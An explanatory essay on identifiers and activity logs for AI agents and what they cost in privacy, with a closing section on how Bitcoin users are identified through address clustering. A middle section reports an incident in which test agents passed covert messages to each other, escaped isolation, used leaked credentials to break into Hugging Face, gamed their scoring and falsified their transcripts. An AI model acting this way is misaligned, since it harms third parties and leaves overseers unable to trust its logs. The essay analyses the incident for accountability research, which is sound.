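# The privacy cost of identifying and logging autonomous AI agents

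## What are agent identifiers and activity logs, and how is the user meant to stay hidden?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools and online services on someone's behalf, with little step-by-step direction. While a chatbot can answer a question about flights to Oslo, an agent can also search the airlines, choose a flight, pay for it and add it to a calendar. Most current agents consist of a language model plus software that lets the model remember earlier steps and call outside programs. Each of these requests is a tool call, in which the agent sends a service, such as an airline's booking system, the details it needs (the arguments) and the service returns a result. The deployer is the company that runs the agent and offers it to the public, and the user is the person or organisation the agent acts for.

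Delegating tasks to agents makes it harder to tell who is responsible for them. An airline that receives a booking may have no way to tell whether a person or a program sent it, whose program it was, or whom to contact if something goes wrong. Researchers, standards bodies and governments have proposed that agents carry identifiers and that someone keep logs of their activity. An agent identifier is a string or credential that others can use to recognise an agent, and it may have other information attached. An activity log is a stored, timed record of an agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Because such a log largely reveals what the user wanted, these proposals usually come with a promise to protect privacy by replacing the user's name with a code in the records and storing the name securely elsewhere.

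### The proposals

Much of the vocabulary comes from Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, and his collaborators. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) proposes agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways for outsiders to learn what they need to know about agents in use. An identifier can identify a specific agent or only show that some agent was involved. Its designer also decides which of the agent's outputs carry it and who can see it. The identifier may link to an "agent card" with further information, such as safety test results, the tools the agent can use, the goals its user has set, and even the user's identity. In the paper's example, members of the public report an agent that runs financial scams. The regulator matches the identifier on the transactions to the agent card and asks the deployer to investigate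 the agent or shut it down.

Real-time monitoring software checks an agent's actions as they happen and can block them, but it doesn't need to store them. Chan and colleagues compare it to a messaging app that deletes a harmful message immediately without keeping the conversation. Some cloud companies already sold language models on similar "no logging" terms, though Google's version still kept logs for 72 hours. A monitor catches only what it can recognise at that moment. If people discover a year later that a hiring agent screened out good candidates, they can't go back and check what it did unless someone kept a log.

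The deployer is best placed to keep the activity logs because every input and output already passes through its machines, while an airline or a bank sees only the requests that reach it. This means the scheme doesn't cover a user who downloads a model and runs it at home without a deployer, and a criminal might do this to avoid being logged.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session with one user. The paper compares this to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies a single plane rather than a model such as the Boeing 747 and leads to that plane's maintenance history. AI systems have no equivalent of a tail number. An API token, the key a program uses to log in to a service, isn't recognized by other services, and a user account does not distinguish between two agents that belong to the same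 user. The proposed ID consists of an identifier (in the simplest version, a code for the system followed by a code for the instance) and attributes, which are any facts attached to it or linked from it. The paper suggests starting with these attributes: the system's documentation, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created this one or that it created.

The links between an agent's ID and those of its sub-agents could help police identify its user. In one scenario, a user's agent creates sub-agents at several deployers and has them make scam phone calls. The telephone company stores an ID with each call, and the police, perhaps with a warrant for the deployers' logs, follow the links back to the original agent and its user. The paper acknowledges that police could also try to trace internet addresses, and that IDs might only save them time. It also warns that an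 attacker could pass off an agent as somebody else's, casting suspicion on an innocent user. It recommends limited experiments with IDs in settings such as large payments, while still letting agents without IDs use services.

A year later, the same group's *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treated IDs as one part of a larger set of shared systems outside the agent that shape what it can do. The part most relevant to privacy is identity binding, which means establishing who a person or company is and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. Under this design, the identity need not be public. Anyone can read a car's licence plate, for example, but the owner's name is in a registry. A trusted intermediary could similarly hold the link and disclose it when needed, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. The paper leaves the question of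 who may ask the intermediary for this information, and on what grounds, to future research, so privacy depends on the least developed part of the design.

### One log entry, field by field

Suppose a user types an instruction to an agent on the morning of 12 November 2026, and the agent buys a plane ticket. The entry below is invented, but its structure follows a sample record by Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft's motivating example is also a flight booking, in which a user asks for a cheap fare, ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket, and cannot tell whether the user's own agent, the booking agency's or the airline's was at fault.

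| Field | Invented value | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 Nov 2026, 08:14:07 UTC | Deployer, airline, payment firm |
| Task code, the same on every record of this errand | task-c52e | Deployer, airline, payment firm |
| Agent identifier | agent-9f27 | Deployer, airline, payment firm |
| On behalf of | user-58301 | Deployer; the others if the deployer passes it on |
| Instruction | "Oslo on Thursday, there by 11 for an interview, home the same night, under £180" | Deployer |
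| Permission | One ticket, up to £180, valid until 09:00 | Deployer, and whichever firm has to check it |
| Tool call | Airline booking service: create booking | Deployer, airline |
| Arguments | London to Oslo and back, 19 Nov, aisle seat; passenger details stored separately | Deployer, airline |
| Result | Booking reference QX7T4M, £164 | Deployer, airline |
| Payment | Card token tok-3381, £164 | Deployer, payment firm |

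In Kühlewind and Birkholz's design, each party records its own part, with no central observer, and an auditor can later use the shared codes to join the records. The auditor can then compare the instruction, the permission and the arguments to check whether the agent bought what the user asked for.

No field in the log contains the user's name. "user-58301" is a pseudonym, a stable label that replaces the name and links the user's records to each other. The identity link, the record that connects the pseudonym to a legal person, is in the deployer's account database, along with an email address and a card number. Someone who steals only the log learns that a traveller has an interview in Oslo, but not the traveller's name.

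The log entry lacks a name only because the deployer stored the passenger's details elsewhere. An airline needs a name to issue a ticket, so the real tool call must have contained one. Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend a related precaution for conversations and tool results, which is to keep a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the data) in the record and store the content elsewhere. Even so, the airline has the passenger's name beside QX7T4M in its reservation system, and the payment firm, or the bank that issued the card, knows whose card is behind the token. If the deployer has given the airline the label "user-58301", an airline employee can match it to the name. Anyone who has both that match and other records under the label can then attach the name to those records too.

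The user's instruction is the log field with no real precedent in an airline's files. Flanagan (2026), who writes about digital identity standards, explains in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that knowing someone visited several airline websites reveals little compared with knowing they told an agent to find a flight suited to a medical condition, below a certain price, and in time for a job interview their employer must not hear about. The deployer has to hold the instruction at least briefly to do the job, so the privacy question is how long it keeps the text and who else receives a copy.

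### Pseudonymous, anonymous, unlinkable

A pseudonymous record replaces the user's name with a label that someone can still trace to the person. An anonymous record has no identity link anywhere, so even the deployer could not find the person behind it. None of the proposals would require anonymity in every case, because investigators could then not identify the person behind an agent's actions. Because a pseudonym stays the same, it also links the user's flight, hotel and pharmacy order in one file, which would not happen if the name were simply left out.

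Unlinkability means that an observer cannot tell whether two actions came from the same user. It is distinct from hiding the user's identity, and a system can provide either without the other. For example, a deployer might give the airline one code for the user and the hotel another, and keep the table that joins them. The airline and the hotel cannot match their files by code, though they might still match them by dates, and the deployer can easily name the user. In another case, someone might open an account under a false name, pay with a prepaid card and use the same agent for years. Perhaps nobody can connect the account to a legal person, but all those years of activity are linked to each other. A claim that logs keep the user private is therefore incomplete unless it specifies from whom.

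A code that links the steps of an errand across services also lets anyone who sees it at several services follow the agent, and by extension the user. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a separate code for each service when nobody needs that link. When an auditor does need it, they suggest encrypting the shared code so that only the auditor can read it.

Giving each session a new instance-level ID would scatter a user's records across many identifiers. But Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that a reloaded session keep its old ID, and that IDs link to those of parent and child agents, because investigators need to trace activity across sessions and agents. These links would also connect more of the user's records under a pseudonym.

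### What the proposers concede

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues acknowledge that although an identifier by itself reveals nothing about the user, the times and details of an agent's activity could let an outsider work out who that user is. They expect pressure to attach more and more information to IDs once they exist. A thief could steal the deployer's table linking IDs to accounts, or an overreaching government could demand it. If an ID includes the user's identity, the first party to receive it may pass it on, which Chan and colleagues admit would be hard to prevent.

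Their earlier paper makes what seems to be the most basic concession, that if agents take over a wide range of human activities, information about agents may amount to information about their users.

 

Chan and colleagues write in *Visibility into AI Agents* that agents may be easier to watch than people because so much of their activity runs through a few deployers, and that governments or the deployers themselves could abuse this. Logs may also count as personal data under European law, for instance when an agent works in a folder of private files. They propose limiting collection according to risk and giving each party only the detail it needs, with names available only when someone shows a compelling need or a third party approves.

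Other risks come from records that build up over time. Services could keep track of the IDs they encounter, as websites do with cookies, and an agent that runs for months would expose much about its user's tastes. Advertisers and political campaigns could then direct their messages to the agent instead of the person. Chan and colleagues add in the 2025 paper that leaked logs could show attackers which agents are worth targeting and which websites those agents frequent, and so where to plant malicious instructions. Weaker anonymity might also deter whistleblowers and expose people to harassment.

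Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that even with the content removed, the codes passed between companies reveal that a task exists, roughly how large it is, and the identity or pseudonym of everyone involved earlier. They consider this a practical risk because companies already use similar tracing data from ordinary computer systems to profile accounts. All these works discuss the risks without measuring them, so they don't establish how often a nameless agent record would lead to a person.

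### What exists in late 2026

No common system for identifying agents is in force. The closest thing to a foundation is OAuth, a protocol that lets one service act on a person's behalf at another without the person's password. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, reports that the IETF's OAuth group held a series of meetings in September to examine whether the protocol's old assumptions hold for software that acts with less human involvement. The proposals the group is discussing vary in maturity, and discussion alone does not make them standards.

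At the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, the OAuth group and WIMSE, a group that works on identity for running software, held a joint session on whether an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. A separate session, AUDIT, dealt with traceability. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, had requested such a session in May, but the IETF declined on 6 July. The November session was exploratory. The IETF agenda ruled out presentations of specific solutions, listed "Privacy & Scope" under the architecture talk and gave the longest slot to open discussion of a possible charter. Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft is still an individual submission and expires in March 2027 unless they renew it.

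Other IETF work treats agent discovery and agent identity separately. In August, reviewers of the charter for a group on agent discovery welcomed its decision to leave stable identifiers out of scope, and noted that WIMSE was adopting a draft on agent identity (IETF, 2026). *Workload Authorization Grant*, another individual draft, by Campbell (2026) and co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI and other organizations, would give each agent an opaque identifier that the platform never reassigns. This is sensible for accountability because an old record can never point to the wrong agent, but if one agent serves one person, the identifier is also a very durable pseudonym for that person. The draft covers only agents that act on their own behalf and leaves agents acting for a user to other mechanisms.

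China, where the state itself runs an online identity system, published seven national standards for connecting agents with one another in June 2026.

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, surveyed the market for agent identity products in April and found that each covers only some stages of the problem. Saviynt and Astrix help firms find and govern their existing agents. HashiCorp's Vault issues short-lived credentials to running software. Vouched sells "Know Your Agent" checks modelled on banks' identity checks, and HUMAN Security helps websites separate authorised agents from malicious bots. The products that issue and check identities use incompatible formats. Vouched has also tried to turn its approach into a shared standard, MCPI, which covers agent identity, proof of delegation and audit trails. According to W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026), the company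 demonstrated MCPI to a group at the World Wide Web Consortium and has donated the specification to outside foundations. The same minutes record that the group had banned AI agents from its own mailing list so that every message could be attributed to an individual.

Company practice lags behind all of this. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6 per cent run them on shared keys. When agents share keys, the log may not show which one acted.

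## What must a record show before anyone can be held to account?

When several agents share one key, a service that wants to stop one of them may have to cut off all of them. Much of the case for identifiers starts from practical problems like this. Chan and colleagues imagine a user who leaves an agent running to recommend films, news and things to buy. The agent works across search engines, shops and discussion forums, and then malfunctions, perhaps because somebody hid instructions in a page it read. It spams the forums, floods services with broken requests and attacks other people's agents without the user noticing.

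Any one service can cancel the agent's access token or block its internet address, but the agent can carry on elsewhere, and the services can't tell that they are all dealing with the same agent. If every request carried the agent's identifier, they could all report it to the deployer, which could then inspect the agent, shut it down and tell the user. Chan and colleagues accept that a user with a good interface might manage this without identifiers, which they see as a backup for people who run many agents and seldom check them. A deployer might also ignore the complaints. But the services never need to learn who the user is.

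In Chan and colleagues' scenario of scam phone calls, by contrast, the user is the culprit and the police are looking for a person. A scammer can choose a deployer that issues no identifiers, so they suggest that the telephone company could refuse to connect agents without one. That would probably work better than relying on scammers to identify their agents voluntarily, but it would also leave an identifier in the telephone company's files whenever an honest user's agent rings a dentist.

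Governments also want identifiers for their own agents. In August 2026 Doug Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence agencies, said the government may need to develop digital "birth certificates" for AI agents, according to Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026). Cossa is worried about permissions, because agencies had been moving towards giving each person and device as little access as possible, but an agent needs a great deal of access to work independently. Cossa argued that the only solution is to "start with a common identity system", which the agencies lack. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) adds that Cossa's office planned to begin testing tools that autumn. This kind of certificate would mostly be used to decide what an agent may access, and Cossa did not say it would have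 to name a private person.

### Does a victim need a name?

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, argue that sooner or later somebody does need the name. Their paper describes China's national identity system for agents, which seals the user's name with the state, and several of them work for the bodies that run it. They distinguish four things that people mean by accountability:

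- Observation: operators or the public can watch what agents do.
- Reputation: an agent has a lasting public identity and a track record, so that others can decide whether to deal with it.
- Prevention: limits and permissions stop a harmful action before it happens.
- Attribution: there is a reliable path, open only through legal process, from a harmful action to a definite person or company that the law can hold responsible.

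He and colleagues consider all four useful, but claim that only attribution has legal force. Someone can watch an anonymous fraudster "in perfect detail and still have no defendant". A bad rating can warn future customers, but it doesn't repay the person who was cheated. Some people will always be harmed, because no safeguard catches everything.

Suppose a user has an agent sell tickets to a concert that doesn't exist, and a buyer loses £400. The buyer can sue the seller only if somebody can find out who the seller is.

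But suing the user is only one way to get £400 back. The buyer's card company might reverse the payment, or the marketplace might refund it, without the buyer learning a name. The buyer may also have a claim against the company that deployed the agent. He and colleagues' definition allows for this, since a company is a legal person too, but their system has little place for deployers. It assumes that agents run on the user's own computer or rented cloud space, where the user is usually the only possible defendant. If a deployer hosts the agent, an identifier that leads only to the deployer still gives the victim someone to pursue. Whether a court would find the deployer liable probably depends on whether the agent malfunctioned or did exactly what a dishonest user asked.

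Attribution may also fail to give the victim a remedy. In the Chinese system, the victim can't look up the user and can only ask the authorities to start a trace. He and colleagues defend this by arguing that any private way to get names would also help the nosy companies the design is supposed to keep out. They acknowledge the drawback, and write that a reader who finds the defence insufficient should reject the model. The authorities might well not bother to trace someone over a £400 ticket, and if they do, the person they find may have no money.

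Hiding names from businesses also weakens the other kinds of accountability. A platform that bans an agent can't ban the person behind it, who can link a new one, and customers can't learn that the new agent belongs to someone who has cheated before. The state registry can partly fix this by revoking the credentials of all of a user's agents at once, without naming the user. Services that check credentials would then reject those agents on their next call. According to He and colleagues, the registry may do this only at the formal request of authorised government agencies, but nobody has yet settled which agencies those are or how a user could appeal.

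A user's name is also useless until someone has tied the harmful act to a particular agent. He et al. treat this as a separate step. In their system, services keep a verified record of each call that requires accountability, and an agent can add its own digital signature to it. But sub-agents that share their parent's key leave identical signatures, so the record can't show which of them acted, and harm that an agent does outside these channels has to be proved with ordinary evidence. Even an excellent registry of users would therefore be of little help to a victim if nobody logged the call.

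### The least that each purpose needs

The claim by He and colleagues holds for lawsuits against users, but people want records of agents for several other purposes. The table lists the minimum information that seems to be enough for five of them.

| Purpose | Least information needed | Who needs it | User's name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking an agent at one service | A label that stays the same each time the agent returns to that service | The service | No |
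| Stopping an agent across services | A label that the deployer can match to the running agent, and a way to contact the deployer | The services and the deployer | No |
| Recalling a faulty model | Which model and version each agent runs on, and who operates it | The model's developer and the deployers | No |
| Recovering money | Which agent made the payment or order, what the user had authorised, and someone able to repay | A bank, marketplace or deployer, and sometimes a court | Only if the user has to pay |
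| Learning from an incident | What the agent received, did and got back, in order, and the model version | Investigators | No |

Apart from prosecution, only recovering money requires a name, and only in some cases. Prosecution would require one, as in the scam calls, because a court can't convict someone it hasn't identified.

A single service can often block an agent using the access tokens it already issues. To also keep out the same user's next agent, it needs a label for the user, but that label can be a pseudonym that no other service uses.

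If all services saw the same code for an agent, they could combine their files on its user. When the agent has a deployer, stopping it everywhere doesn't require a shared code. Each service could complain to the deployer under its own code for the agent, and the deployer could match the codes. A shared code is simpler, and it still works if the deployer ignores complaints, because the services can warn one another directly. An agent that the user runs at home has no deployer, so a shared code, or a registry like the Chinese one, may be the only option.

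A recall concerns the model, so it requires even less information about people. The system code in Chan and colleagues' identifier changes whenever the underlying model does, so if a version turns out to be dangerous, everyone can see which agents run on it. Manufacturers use serial numbers in much the same way to recall a faulty batch of toasters. The information has to be current, but Chan and colleagues note that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document describing the system.

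Of the purposes a record can serve, learning from an incident is the hardest to reconcile with privacy. It requires much more information than the others, including the user's instructions, although it doesn't require a name.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 gives a rare look at what investigators used. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but many began leaving one another messages in the folder names of an internal server that supplied software packages. They also found ways to reach the internet through that server, collected credentials that other people had accidentally published, and between 11 and 13 July used those credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models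 and datasets.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes the victim's side. The company ran AI analysis over a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and within hours had a timeline, a list of the credentials touched, and a way to tell real damage from decoys. It closed the hole, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and reported the attack to the police. Throughout, it didn't know whose agents they were or which model they ran on. It thought the model might be a hosted one with its safeguards bypassed, or an openly available one with no restrictions.

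The identification came four days later, partly by luck. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an alert on 19 July led its staff to investigate their own systems. They found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in a third party's account. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and had found OpenAI's server name and the same third-party account in its own evidence. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), compiled from OpenAI's talk at a security conference, describes the same events.

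No agent identifier was involved in this. The nearest equivalent in Hugging Face's systems was the user credentials the agents had picked up, which belonged to other people. An investigator who took a credential as proof of who was acting would have gone after its owner, whose only mistake was letting it leak. Chan and colleagues fear similar false accusations from forged identifiers, so they say an identifier should never be the only evidence in an investigation. Even if OpenAI had attached an identifier, it might not have reached Hugging Face, because the agents sent their requests through a server they had compromised and through other companies' web tools.

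OpenAI could then reconstruct far more than Hugging Face, because it had the agents' own records. It invited outside investigators, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports what three of them found in six days at OpenAI's offices. The team had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' improvised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the reasoning the models wrote out before acting. They established that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They could identify the agent that first posted working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, called 38148c, and the one that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers the next afternoon.

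They could also work out why it happened. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as set. These agents had found a way to calculate the flag, but in their reasoning they assumed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and fail them for getting it the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scoring worked. OpenAI's figures fit this account. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. This finding suggests fixing or removing the impossible tasks, and nobody could have got it from a list of who connected to what and when.

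Even so, most transcripts were missing a little activity, and none gave the time of each action, so METR had to estimate the times. OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could remove confidential material from the published report. METR had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading, and says it can't rule out that it was misled.

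More seriously for anyone relying on activity logs, some agents had falsified theirs. They developed a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran, and METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, roughly 7 per cent. The cases it caught were small tests, such as a command that should have printed "REAL" but returned "SPOOFTEST". OpenAI's report says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless they describe different runs.

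The existing records were also enough to give an early warning. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to a test run in which agents were using the package server as a message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The later shutdown of the models is a small example of a recall. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the whole family of research models by 23 July, then found another, little-used version and shut that down on 29 July.

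The agents belonged to a laboratory testing its own models, so there was no private user whose identity link had to be opened. Once the two companies had compared notes, the responsible party was a known company. The incident is therefore good evidence that logs are useful, but almost no evidence about whether names are. OpenAI could also give outsiders more than a thousand unredacted transcripts without exposing customers, because they contained test exercises. Had the agents been working for customers, the same disclosure would have included what each customer had asked for. The privacy question will come up again, because METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate or review the worst of them, as The Decoder reported after the break-in.

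### Getting round the record

If Hugging Face's attackers had run an openly available model on their own machines, as the company thought possible, there would have been no deployer with transcripts to examine. Hugging Face would still have had its own log, which was enough to block them and repair the damage, but nobody could have explained why they attacked.

One response is to make self-run agents carry identifiers too. Chan and colleagues suggest a free automated service to issue them, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which provides security certificates to websites. They warn that without such a service, websites and other services that require identifiers would lock out people who run their own agents or push them towards a deployer. The Chinese system includes self-run agents from the start, but joining is voluntary and running an unregistered agent remains legal. How many people join will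 depend on how many services require it, and people planning crimes will probably stay out for as long as they can.

Even when a deployer does everything properly, a user can also avoid the links between agents by manually copying the contents of one session into a new one, which then has no recorded parent. A deployer could look for such copies by comparing the text of all of a user's sessions, but Chan and colleagues think that such an invasive measure may be justified only when the stakes are high.

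Some people will borrow identifiers from their owners. An owner can also use an identifier to buy something for a friend, as adults buy alcohol for teenagers. Chan and colleagues expect the risk to the lender's reputation to discourage some of this, but they doubt that anyone could track the rest.

Stand-ins are the hardest to deal with, because every part of the record can be genuine. Someone pays, pressures or tricks another person into passing the identity check, then uses agents registered in that person's name. He and colleagues point out that real-name systems have always produced a black market in verified accounts, and they expect theirs to do the same. Their system checks a person's face once and then lets that person register any number of agents, so a fraudster needs only one stand-in for a whole fleet. A trace then leads to the registered person, who may know nothing about the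 fraud and have no money to repay it. To find whoever recruited the stand-in, the police must do the same kind of detective work they would have done without the registry. Honest users have no reason to use a stand-in, so the trace identifies them more reliably than it identifies fraudsters.

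## How were Bitcoin users identified from public transactions?

Bitcoin, a digital currency that began in 2009, is probably the best-documented test of how well pseudonyms protect people. A network of computers, rather than a bank, maintains one shared list of every payment, the blockchain, which anybody can download. Payers and payees appear on it only as addresses, random strings of characters that a user's software (a wallet) can generate for free and in any number. An address is a pseudonym like "user-58301" in the invented log entry, but it ought to be safer because a user can have thousands of addresses and no central table connects them to names.

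Investigators identify Bitcoin users by working out which addresses probably have the same owner, then looking for a name linked to any one of them.

### Inputs, outputs and change

A Bitcoin wallet holds separate amounts, like banknotes in a purse, rather than a single balance. Each time someone pays a user, the blockchain records an output, which is an amount attached to one of the user's addresses. To spend that output, the user's wallet must sign with the address's private key, a number that only the owner should have. A transaction takes one or more earlier outputs as its inputs and turns them into new outputs.

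A Bitcoin transaction must spend an output in full. Someone who has an output of 5 bitcoins and owes a shop 2 therefore creates a transaction with two new outputs, 2 for the shop and 3 in change for themselves. Many wallets send the change to a newly generated address, and the blockchain doesn't mark which output is the change. Möser and Narayanan (2021), in *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*, counted 495 million transactions with two outputs up to June 2021, about three quarters of the total.

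### The two clustering rules

The co-spending rule, which researchers call the multi-input heuristic, assigns all the input addresses of a transaction to one owner, because making the transaction requires the private key for every input and people seldom share those keys. Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, pointed out this privacy weakness in the paper that introduced the currency and advised users to generate new keys for each transaction.

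The change rule assigns the change output to the sender, because change is the sender's own money. Analysts have to infer which output is the change. An output sent to a new address that nobody uses again is probably change, since shops and other payees often reuse their addresses. An output with a round amount is probably the payment. Change usually comes back in the same address format as the inputs. If a transaction has several inputs and one output is smaller than all of them, that output is probably the change, because a wallet paying only that amount would have needed just one input.

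Applying both rules to the whole blockchain sorts addresses into clusters, groups that probably each have one owner. In the invented example below, three transactions join five addresses. Amounts are in thousandths of a bitcoin and leave out the small fee on each transaction.

| Transaction | Inputs | Outputs | What an observer concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (3) and B (4) | 6 to an online pharmacy, 1 to C | A and B share an owner because their coins were spent together. C is the change, since A alone could have paid 1. |
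| 2 | C (1) | 0.4 to a newspaper, 0.6 to D | The newspaper's address has received many payments before, while D is new and nobody reuses it. D is the change. |
| 3 | D (0.6) and E (5) | 5.6 to a friend | D and E share an owner. |

The observer now has A, B, C, D and E in one cluster. The co-spending rule alone would have produced three groups (A with B, C by itself, and D with E), leaving the pharmacy order unconnected to address E. The friend's address stays out of the cluster because the observer can't reliably tell from a single-output transaction whether the money changed hands.

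### From a cluster to a name

Suppose the 5 units at address E came from an exchange, a company that sells bitcoin for ordinary money. If the exchange checks its customers' identity documents, it knows which customer withdrew 5 units to E. It can then link that customer's name to A, B, C and D, and so to the pharmacy order, even if the customer placed the order years before opening the exchange account.

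Outsiders can often see that the coins came from that exchange, because its addresses form a large, well-known cluster, but they can't see which customer received them. The police can ask the exchange who the customer was, so *Argumentation Schemes for Blockchain Deanonymization* (2023) describes a link to an exchange as arguably the most important fact an investigator can attach to a cluster.

For *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013), Sarah Meiklejohn and colleagues labelled clusters of addresses by making 344 transactions with exchanges, gambling sites, shops and other services, and noting which addresses the services used. They then applied both rules to the whole blockchain. With some further labels from public sources, this linked well over a million addresses to a service or an online username. Most of the names were those of companies, so the study didn't identify Bitcoin users in general.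 But it showed that much of the money passed through a few large services, where an authority with the power to demand customer records could find out who was paying whom.

Advertisers can sometimes get a name without any such power. *When the Cookie Meets the Blockchain*, a 2017 paper by Steven Goldfeder and colleagues, examined 130 online merchants that accepted Bitcoin and found that at least 53 passed payment details to outside companies, mostly through advertising and analytics trackers embedded in their websites. A tracking company that learns somebody spent $47.30 at 14:02 can convert the price at that minute's exchange rate and search the blockchain for a payment of that size. Often only one transaction fits. The company may already know the customer's name or email address from the same website or another one, and it can then use the co-spending rule to find other purchases it did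 not track. Because the blockchain is permanent, the company can do this with old records too.

### How often are the clusters right?

An early test of the co-spending rule relied on a flaw in some lightweight wallets, programs that don't keep their own copy of the blockchain. The flaw let Jonas Nick, a student at ETH Zurich, extract the addresses of 37,585 wallets and check the rule against them. According to *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019), the rule would have joined 69.34 per cent of addresses on average.

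In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering*, Harrigan and Fretter (2016) studied Bitcoin's first seven years to find out why address clustering worked so well. Users kept reusing addresses and combining coins from different addresses when they didn't have to, and large services did so on a huge scale. Harrigan and Fretter counted 1,955 clusters of at least a thousand addresses each, which together had created 23 per cent of all transaction outputs. Anyone who could name these clusters would know at least one party to a large share of Bitcoin payments. Clusters also grew slowly, typically by one address at a time, so an analyst's earlier conclusions rarely changed suddenly.

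When two large clusters did merge, the cause was often a mistake. For a time, the exchange Mt. Gox let customers import their own private keys, so it could spend coins from a customer's old address in the same transaction as other people's coins. The co-spending rule treated everyone involved as one owner, and the resulting cluster grew to more than 10 million addresses. In this type of mistake, called cluster collapse, a single wrong link joins two entire clusters.

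The change rule is more prone to collapse because it involves more guessing. To measure how well change can be guessed, Möser and Narayanan collected transactions whose change was revealed later, for instance when a user spent it together with a coin from the original address. After removing doubtful cases, they had 35.26 million transactions, on which they tested 26 clues. Most of the clues were rarely wrong, but each typically identified only 10 to 30 per cent of the change outputs. A machine-learning model that combined the clues identified 82 per cent, while mistaking 0.06 per cent of payments for change. A simple vote among the clues identified about 39 per cent at the same error rate.

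They then ran the model on 310 million other transactions and accepted only its most confident predictions. Merging clusters based on all of these predictions still produced a single cluster of 223.9 million addresses, which included 113 of the 273 services whose addresses they could label. They prevented most of these wrong merges by also using the model's predictions about payments. If A had probably paid B, they did not merge A's cluster with B's. Only seven wrong merges between labelled services remained. There were 60 when they loosened the threshold so that the model mistook 1 per cent of payments for change.

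For comparison, they also applied the Meiklejohn team's test for change addresses (those that appear only once) without the manual checks the team had recommended, and it put 177 of the labelled services into one cluster. More recently, *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (Schnoering, Bresson and Vazirgiannis, 2026) tries to repair clusters after they have been formed. It trains a neural network to place addresses near each other when their payment patterns suggest one owner, then flags any merge that joins addresses too far apart.

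Möser and Narayanan's known cases came mostly from people who reuse addresses, so their figures probably overstate how well the method works on careful users. The figures also depend on the co-spending rule being right, and a July 2026 study weakens that assumption. In *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering*, Müller, Elsner and colleagues (2026) tested the rule on lists of addresses that European crypto firms must by law report to the authorities. Among the listed addresses, the rule never merged two firms and joined 71 per cent of the pairs that belonged together, though one large firm accounts for much of that. But the clusters also contained unlisted addresses. Counting those reduced precision to 0.36 and recall to 0.44, and for some firms the rule failed almost completely. The precision figure may be too low if the firms' lists were incomplete, but a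 cluster that contains an exchange's addresses can't be assumed to contain only that exchange's addresses.

### Checking a commercial tool against seized records

Police forces mostly buy their clusters from companies that combine the rules with other clues and with labels their staff have collected. The largest is Chainalysis. Outsiders usually can't check its work because they don't know the true owners. Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg (2025) were able to check it in *Ghost Clusters* because they had records that the authorities had seized from three illegal services: BestMixer, which disguised the origin of bitcoins, and the hidden online marketplaces Hansa Market and Wall Street Market.

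Lubbertsen and colleagues interviewed investigators about how they use tools like Chainalysis's, then compared Chainalysis's data with the seized records to see which of the services' addresses it had recognised, how much of the money flowing through them it had captured, and whether it had found the addresses that played particular roles. Chainalysis had between 24.54 and 94.85 per cent of what the records showed, and false positives came to less than 0.5 per cent. The researchers call its results a reliable lower bound, meaning that an investigator can trust what the tool attributes to a service but shouldn't assume it has found everything.

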